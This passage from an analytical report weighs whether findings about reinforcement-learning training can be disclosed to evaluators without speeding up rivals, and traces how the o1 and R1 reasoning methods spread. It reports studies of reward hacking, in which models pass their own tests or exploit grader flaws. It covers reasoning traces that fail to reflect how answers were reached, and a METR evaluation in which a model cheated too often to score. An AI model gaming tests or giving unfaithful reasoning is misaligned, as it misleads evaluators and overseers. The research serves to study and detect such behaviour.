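These results cover three related models of up to 8 billion parameters, one training algorithm and one mathematics dataset. Wei and colleagues leave open whether RELEX works for programming or for other families of models. RELEX fails badly if the trainer chooses the wrong starting window. When they used the first 50 steps to predict the 8-billion-parameter model at step 1,000, the predicted model scored 22.7%, far below the original model's score before training. When they used the first 125 steps, it scored 85.6%. But the longer window lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 50.9%. A trainer would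 have to test several predictions to find a good one, but that takes much less compute than finishing the run.

Later work has continued in the same direction. *OPDArena* (2026) scaled the total weight change in trained models up and down. Models trained with RLVR did best when their weights were moved past the point where training had stopped, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning did best when their weights were moved part of the way back toward their starting values. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) examines whether combining two saved checkpoints can outperform every checkpoint in the run without further training. This work complicates the case for releasing checkpoints as evidence, because the same checkpoints that let outsiders study how a model changed could also be used to improve it without more training.

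### Checking whether the written reasoning matters

Other diagnostics mainly help people decide how far to trust a model. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined whether RLVR makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties before and after training.

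The first, causal importance, is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probabilities barely differ even when most of the reasoning is missing, the answer was effectively fixed before the model began its explanation.

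The second, sufficiency, is whether someone else could reach an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to another language model, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks that ended with low scores for both, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. Written reasoning on such tasks may reveal little about how the model chose its answer, which matters to evaluators who rely on it to spot bad intentions.

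Yu and colleagues also found two remedies, only one of which raised accuracy. The first was to reward causal importance or sufficiency alongside correct answers. This improved the reasoning but left accuracy about the same, so a trainer interested only in test scores would gain nothing from the extra measurements it requires. The second was to train the model on a stronger model's explanations before RLVR. On eight tasks where the reasoning had been poor, this improved both properties and, with enough examples, raised final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%, which makes it a better training method as well as a safety measure.

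Even the measurements could save a trainer some money. If reasoning doesn't help on a task, the trainer can leave it out and generate much shorter answers. Scores before training only roughly indicate which tasks these will be, so finding them would take some trial and error.

### Detecting and predicting reward hacking

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete training record cannot reveal reward hacking unless it includes information about correctness from outside the verifier. If a verifier accepts 100 answers, the record is the same whether all 100 are right or 40 of them exploit a flaw in the verifier. An evaluator therefore needs another check, such as a separate set of tests, in addition to a company's logs.

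*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking. The training uses written grading criteria instead of a strict verifier. The researchers deliberately put known biases into the grading, so they could identify the step at which the model began to exploit them and compare the agent's finding with it. This does not necessarily contradict the argument about verifiers, since an agent that can judge answers independently brings in outside information. A trainer could use the agent's warning to stop a run before it wastes more compute.

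In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict reward hacking before training began. They gave models programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, the model could write its own tests and earn full reward by passing them. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

SimHack tracks only the probabilities that the model will solve each problem, cheat or fail in some other way, without simulating its weights. It draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities according to how real models responded to similar rewards. Cheating on one problem can therefore make cheating on others more likely. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset of cheating for eight unseen training plans on a 4-billion-parameter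 model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were less accurate, with an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies so much from run to run.

An evaluator could use such a forecast to question a risky training plan, but trainers can also use it to improve their training. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones, and the rate of correct answers without cheating was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The experiments also showed that starting with easy problems, a common practice, could make hacking begin earlier. The tool that predicts hacking therefore also helps trainers get more useful training from the same problems.

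### Diagnostics that explain instability

The case for separation is weaker for research on why training breaks down. Dong and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its internal parts. During a run, the gap between the token probabilities computed by the software that writes its answers and those computed by the software that updates its weights grew by 88%. A similar gap in an ordinary model grew by 2% over the same number of steps.

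They traced the growth to rules that give some tokens more influence than others. One such rule, clipping, is supposed to stabilise training by ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much, but in this model, stronger clipping made the gap grow faster. Giving unlikely tokens just 20% more weight also made the gap start growing, while changing token weights at random did not. They concluded that the cause was a consistent bias, which can keep pushing the model in the wrong direction.

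An evaluator could ask a company to report the gap as a sign of an unhealthy run. But the explanation mainly helps trainers, who can use it to decide which rules to avoid. A known correction for the mismatch slowed the gap's growth and raised the model's scores on a mathematics test.

Li and colleagues moved even more directly from studying training dynamics to improving training. They sorted tokens by attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention. Training on only the 20% with the most concentrated attention was stable, but performance levelled off at a lower level. Training on only the 20% with the most scattered attention collapsed in five of eight runs, although the other three did unusually well on hard problems. Li and colleagues then emphasised the tokens with concentrated attention early in training and those with scattered attention later. An 8-billion-parameter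 model's average score rose from 34.4% to 37.4%.

### A test for separability

These cases suggest testing whether a finding about training can be stated in a form that helps an evaluator without making training cheaper or models more capable in general. If the test counted every gain to a trainer, almost no finding would pass, because a trainer who learns, for example, that a model's reasoning is unreliable can try to fix it. The table applies this test. The run-specific statements in quotation marks are invented examples.

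| Research | What authors or developers could tell an evaluator | What a trainer would gain from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "The weights stopped moving in a straight line at step 900" | The knowledge that they had been moving in one, which suggests the shortcut | Fails |
| AlphaRL and RELEX | An early part of the run predicts a model that scores about as well as the trained one | The outline of a cheaper method | Fails |
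| Li and colleagues | Tokens with scattered attention make training unstable | A way to choose which tokens to emphasise | Fails |
| Dong and colleagues | "The gap between the two sets of probabilities doubled" | Very little, unless the statement includes the cause | The measurement passes; the explanation fails |
| Yu and colleagues | The reasoning mattered less after training on 19 of 40 tasks | A hint that some tasks need no written reasoning | Mostly passes |
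| Deng and colleagues | "We expect hacking to take over at step 300 and will stop at step 200" | Nothing without the simulator | The forecast passes; the simulator fails |
| Log-reading agent | "The agent found signs of hacking from step 300" | Nothing without the agent | The result passes; the agent partly fails |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | Training logs alone cannot reveal hacking | No saving, only a reason to check answers independently | Passes |

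Descriptions of one model's behaviour can usually be separated from faster training, but explanations of what drives training usually cannot. An evaluator can measure whether a particular model cheats without knowing how to change that behaviour. Researchers who find the cause of a problem have usually also found something a trainer can adjust. The linear path is an extreme case, because the finding alone suggests a way to shorten training.

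Whether a finding passes the test also depends on what trainers already know, so the same finding can fail when researchers first make it and pass a year later. If a company had mentioned in 2024 that its model's weights moved in a straight line during training, it would have given competitors a valuable hint. Now that AlphaRL and RELEX are public, trainers would learn almost nothing from hearing that another run did the same.

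Several of the mixed cases fit the disclosure ladder, in which researchers publish some material and share the rest with vetted outsiders. For example, Deng and colleagues could publish their simulator's forecasts and let only selected evaluators use the simulator. However, evaluators who can't inspect it would have to trust the forecasts. The simulator's accuracy is known only for small models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, so outsiders would have good reason to test it in other settings.

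If a paper fails the test, its authors must still decide whether to publish by weighing safety against faster progress, and the ratio test is meant for that. For RELEX, a large part of the safety benefit would have to come from the faster training itself.

### Whether predictable training makes models safer

People who favour publication can reply that stable, predictable training itself improves safety. Evaluators can report a faulty reward, but only trainers can replace it, so a test that favours findings trainers cannot use might exclude the research most likely to improve the models. SimHack is good evidence for this reply, because reordering the same problems both delayed cheating and raised the rate of honest solutions.

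Predictability could also give evaluators more warning. Wang and colleagues noticed that weights stopped following a straight line around the time that entropy collapsed and the model's answers lost their variety. They could not tell which happened first. If the weights change first, evaluators could use that change to anticipate the collapse. They might even use RELEX to build a likely future version of a model after 75 steps and test it for dangerous behaviour before the real one is trained.

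So far there is little evidence that such a preview would be accurate. Wei and colleagues compared the predicted changes in their smallest model's weights with the real changes, using a scale on which 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, by which time the predicted change was also 2.7 times too large. The predicted and real models had nearly the same mathematics score but quite different weights, so they might also differ in how often they cheat, refuse a request or admit uncertainty.

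Stable training can also produce undesirable results. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy often improved while the written reasoning became less informative. The safety benefit depends on the trainer's aims. Stability helps a developer who wants an honest model avoid accidents, but it also helps someone training a model to attack computer systems, who wastes less money on failed runs.

Researchers could test the strongest version of the reply at modest cost by repeating the RELEX experiments on small models and comparing the predicted and fully trained versions on refusals, calibration and reward hacking as well as mathematics. If the two versions behaved alike, evaluators could use the shortcut to preview a model's future behaviour. If they matched only on mathematics, the shortcut's main benefit would be cheaper training.

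## Whether withholding a method delays others

Withholding a training method delays other people only until they discover it, learn it from someone else or reach the same result another way. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Strong competitors needed about four months to match it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model of similar ability, along with most of its method. Less experienced groups relied on that release much more than strong competitors did, so OpenAI's secrecy probably held them back for longer.

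### From o1 to open reproductions

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contained no training recipe, but competitors could conclude from it that the approach worked and that scaling it up would improve results further. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning and published charts in which accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time to think before answering. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and cited competitive advantage as one reason for this.

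Outsiders at first looked for a more complicated method than they needed. In October 2024, *O1 Replication Journey* explored trees of reasoning steps and rewards for individual steps. It did not aim to match o1, which it described as extremely difficult with so little information. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) still treated search, in which a model explores many possible solutions, as one of four key components of an o1-like system.

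By then DeepSeek already had a competing model. On 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek (2024) launched R1-Lite-Preview, which it said matched o1-preview, the early version of o1 available to the public. *Reasoning Revealed* gives R1-Lite-Preview's AIME score as 52.5%, against 44.6% for o1-preview, but the DeepSeek model did worse on science questions, practical coding and logic puzzles. According to Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* (2024), DeepSeek had not shared details of the model's training.

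DeepSeek published the full R1 model in January 2025 and explained that it had used GRPO with simple rules for checking answers, and no search. In the same week the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi k1.5* (2025), which described another model with results close to o1's. In March a group from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong released *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models.

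| Date | Release | What the developer disclosed | What it withheld | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1 | Reinforcement learning works, and more of it works better | Method, weights and raw reasoning | 74% |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | The model's reasoning, through a chatbot | Method and weights | 52.5% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Main method and weights | Training data and many settings | 79.8% |
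| 17 March 2025 | DAPO | Algorithm, code and data | Little that others needed to repeat the run | 50%, with a 32-billion-parameter model |
| 17 September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 in the journal *Nature* | Detailed settings, reward design and samples of the data | Most of the training data | Same model as in January |

### What DeepSeek's first account left out

A published method can leave out details that others need to reproduce its results. When the DAPO team first applied ordinary GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, the model scored 30% on AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. Other groups were having similar trouble, so the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details. After several changes, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

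In one of these changes, the DAPO team raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28%. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one step, so unusual ideas spread slowly and the model soon writes nearly the same answer every time. In September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues disclosed in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that DeepSeek had already set the limit to 10, or 1,000%, for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which would let the same token rise to 11%. They warned that a low setting could make the model worse.

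Outsiders thus had a working remedy six months before DeepSeek published its own. The DAPO team made up for the missing details within about eight weeks of R1's release, though it may have started before the release. Because the team published its code, other groups did not have to repeat the work. A month later, *VAPO* (2025) reported better results than DAPO after restoring the reward-predicting network that GRPO had removed. Several recipes evidently work, so if a company hides one, its competitors can still find others.

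### The announcement, the method and the weights

Other developers could learn from the news that o1 worked, from DeepSeek's method and from R1's weights. The order of events helps to separate the effects of these three sources.

The most capable companies needed, at most, to know that a model like o1 existed. DeepSeek built its November preview with no published recipe for such a model, and Moonshot could not have built Kimi k1.5 from a paper that came out the same week. Moonshot's recipe also had its own features. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, Moonshot first trained the model on long examples of reasoning, and later added a round of reinforcement learning that shortened its answers to AIME problems by about 20%.

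These companies might also have succeeded without the news. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and was already using it to train models on mathematics. *Tulu 3*, published in November 2024, covered training with verifiable rewards. The announcement may only have persuaded companies to put more people and processors into research they had already begun, and nobody outside them can say how much time that saved.

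DeepSeek's method mattered more to everyone else. University researchers had known for months that o1 used reinforcement learning, but there were too many possible designs to test, and some of the most popular involved elaborate search. R1 gave them a simple design that worked. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Scientific American* that almost all research in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way ("Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper").

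The weights gave outsiders a faster route, because they could have R1 write worked solutions and train smaller models to imitate them. DeepSeek had done this itself with 800,000 examples, which it kept private. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how other groups had used R1 to generate replacements by May 2025, the largest with 1.4 million examples. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the largest set scored 72.7% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's own version. DAPO, which used reinforcement learning alone on a base model of the same size, had reached 50%.

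At that size, then, outsiders gained more from R1's weights than from its method. Leaked test questions probably do not explain the result. Most replication teams did not report checking their data for them, but the Light-R1 team did, and its model scored 73%.

Releasing the weights also makes secrecy about the method less effective against misuse. Someone who wants a general reasoning model can download R1 instead of training one. DeepSeek acknowledged that further training could remove a public model's safety protections. Keeping the method secret would still hinder someone who wanted to train the model on a new kind of task, but that person would start from a much stronger model.

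### How GPT-3-like models spread

Case studies from 2022 covered nine language models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. The developers nearly always published their algorithms and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update), but they were less willing to share anything else. They kept the training code private for five of the models and released the full training data for only one.

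The researcher who did the studies estimated how much these choices had sped up or delayed two groups that built open alternatives. EleutherAI, a research collective of mostly part-time contributors, built GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, and Meta built a model as large as GPT-3. The estimates are informed guesses with wide 90% ranges.

| What OpenAI did | Group | Estimated effect | 90% range |
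|---|---|---|---|
| Published GPT-3's hyperparameters | EleutherAI | Saved two weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| Withheld the training code | EleutherAI | Cost two months | 1–6 months |
| Withheld the training code | Meta | Cost two weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Withheld the data and the code for preparing it | EleutherAI | Cost four weeks | 1–10 weeks |

Not having OpenAI's code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta, which had more engineers and more experience. But this accounted for only a small part of EleutherAI's wait. The group worked on its code for about 14 months, and would still have needed about a year even with OpenAI's code. The published hyperparameters also saved imitators an estimated 8% of the computing cost of reproducing GPT-3 by leaving them fewer settings to test.

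Withholding a method can delay others for long only if the method is the main thing they lack. OpenAI published the main details of how it made GPT-3, but comparable open models still took about two years to appear. To match it, a group had to train a very large model from scratch, and few had the processors or the engineers. Open models comparable to o1 appeared after about four months, even though OpenAI had not published the main details of its method. By late 2024 many groups already had a strong base model and needed only to add a stage of reinforcement learning.

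The same researcher gave a 70% chance that the leading developers would become more secretive each year, and a 70% chance that at least one developer would stay close to the leaders and deliberately spread its capabilities. Later events fit both forecasts. DeepSeek released R1, while OpenAI did not disclose the architecture or training methods of its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, according to The Batch's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

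### Staff and model outputs

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of methods with them, as many of those who left Google DeepMind for its competitors presumably did. Researchers who stay can also give competitors useful hints about what to investigate. For example, members of the o1 team said publicly that they had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought.

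A competitor can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. It doesn't need to learn how the developer produced those abilities. Before R1 came out, one group was already sending hard problems to o1 through OpenAI's paid service and training its own model on the answers. Zeng and colleagues objected that the stronger model's abilities limit what such imitation can achieve. But a company can catch up through distillation and then continue with its own reinforcement learning.

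Large companies have used distillation too. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, as The Batch notes, although Microsoft was OpenAI's partner.

It is hard for outsiders to prove how much a model owes to distillation. In January 2025, news reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages containing AI-generated text, and *DeepSeek-R1* mentions that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek was right, but he thought other groups' replications showed that its method could work without such copying.

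In 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model built without distilling or adapting another developer's model. In Microsoft's own tests it scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it trailed other models on graduate-level science and on coding by AI agents. A large company can therefore do without distillation, at least in mathematics, but distillation may save smaller companies a lot of time.

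Keeping a method secret does nothing to prevent distillation. To prevent it, a company has to restrict who can use the model or show users less of its reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Those restrictions also make it harder for outside researchers to study how the model reasons.

### Rediscovery by AI agents

AI agents could shorten how long a competitor needs to find a method independently. They are well suited to finding efficiency methods, because a program can measure both the compute a training run uses and the score of the resulting model. If one attempt took a day on one processor, 64 processors could make 256 attempts in four days. A method that worked in such small runs might still fail on a large model.

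In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 invent machine-learning tasks, write a basic solution to each one and then try to improve on it, with up to 256 attempts per task. GPT-5 beat the basic solution at least once on 64.9% of the 555 tasks that ran properly, but did so consistently on only 31.5%. Some of these improvements were probably easy, since GPT-5 had written the basic solutions itself. The experiment did not test whether agents can reproduce a paper on RLVR, which would usually take more computation and more steps.

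Cai and colleagues summarise earlier tests, including PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate published papers. Those agents could follow established procedures but struggled to plan and to find new methods over long projects. The tests date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so today's agents should do considerably better.

METR tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2026, but the model cheated so often that METR could not give it a reliable score. The Batch reports that the model could work alone for 11.3 hours if METR counted its shortcuts as failures, and for more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A company that used agents to search for training methods would have the same difficulty. An agent told to raise a test score might train a model on the test questions, so someone would have to check each apparent discovery on new questions.

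Researchers could test rediscovery directly by giving one set of agents only the headline of an unpublished paper, such as "training costs a fifth as much", and another set no information. If the first set found an equally good method much sooner, companies would know that announcing a result gives away much of the secret.

### Why the open-weight lag does not measure secrecy

An open-weight model usually appears some time after a closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek released R1's weights about four months after o1 appeared. That lag reflects differences in computing power, data, staff and the timing of releases, as well as any delay caused by secrecy. Open models took about two years to match GPT-3, although OpenAI had disclosed more about GPT-3 than about o1, so secrecy cannot explain why that lag was longer.

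The lag could overstate the effect of secrecy. If the leading companies published every method on the day they discovered it, they would still have more processors than their competitors and could still release better models first. If a competitor needed four months to obtain enough computing power and finish its own training run, the lag would be four months even without secrecy.

The comparison could also understate how much withholding a method delays others. Distillation lets a competitor copy abilities without knowing the method, so a company might keep a method secret for a year and still see rivals match its scores in three months. The comparison also leaves out models that closed companies use internally but have not released. And developers of open-weight models often keep some of their own methods private, so publishing a model's weights does not mean that its developer's methods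 have spread.

To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to compare methods that companies published with similar ones they withheld, and find out when competitors began to use each one. Companies rarely disclose when they started using a method, so the researchers would need access to the companies' internal records.

### What a six-month embargo could buy

Google DeepMind's reported embargo on some papers lasts six months. Its effect depends on how long competitors would need to find the method themselves, counting from the day the company would otherwise have published it:

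delay = the shorter of the embargo and the time competitors need

| Time competitors need | Delay from a six-month embargo | Delay from permanent secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |

If all three cases are equally likely, the embargo delays competitors by an average of 4.7 months, and permanent secrecy delays them by 6.7 months. The embargo achieves about 70% of the delay from permanent secrecy, and everyone else can eventually read the paper. If AI agents made their research twice as fast, competitors would need one, three or six months, and the average delay from the embargo would fall to 3.3 months.

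The calculation treats competitors as a single group, but secrecy can end for everyone as soon as one of them publishes. Suppose that each competitor has a 10% chance of finding the method in any given month. The chance that nobody has found it after six months is 53% with one competitor and 4% with five working independently. Competitors read the same papers and try similar ideas, so the real figure for five would be somewhat higher. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 lost much of its effect in January 2025 because DeepSeek published what it had found.

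Competitors' decisions, which the company cannot control, matter especially for misuse, because a criminal group may be unable to discover the method by itself. Such a group has to wait until the embargo ends, or until a competitor publishes the method or releases a model that makes it unnecessary.

Even permanent secrecy delays others only temporarily, because researchers find other ways to save computation. If they halved the computation needed every nine months, as they did in image recognition for a decade, they would make up for the lack of a fivefold saving in about 21 months. Nobody knows whether progress in RLVR will continue at that rate.

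An embargo also has costs, since outside researchers cannot check the method or use it in their own work. These costs last for the whole embargo, while the benefit stops once competitors have the method. If both are steady from month to month, an embargo is worthwhile when:

benefit per month × months of delay > cost per month × months of embargo

If competitors would need at least six months to develop a method themselves, a six-month embargo is worthwhile as long as the monthly benefit of delaying them exceeds the monthly harm from secrecy. If they would need only two months, the monthly benefit has to be more than three times the monthly harm, because six months of secrecy would delay them by only two. A two-month embargo would then delay them just as much with a third of the harm. The company could shorten its embargo if it learned that others had the method, but competitors that keep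 their own methods secret will not tell it.

A short delay is most useful when someone has a specific task to finish during it. Suppose a company discovers a cheap way to train models that find software flaws. It could use the method privately to search widely used programs and give their developers three months to repair the flaws it finds. If competitors need six or twelve months to discover the method, three months of secrecy is enough for that work, and another three would add little. If competitors need only two months, the developers still get a head start on the most serious flaws. The company would do better not to announce its success in the meantime, because other groups might start looking for the method once they knew it existed.
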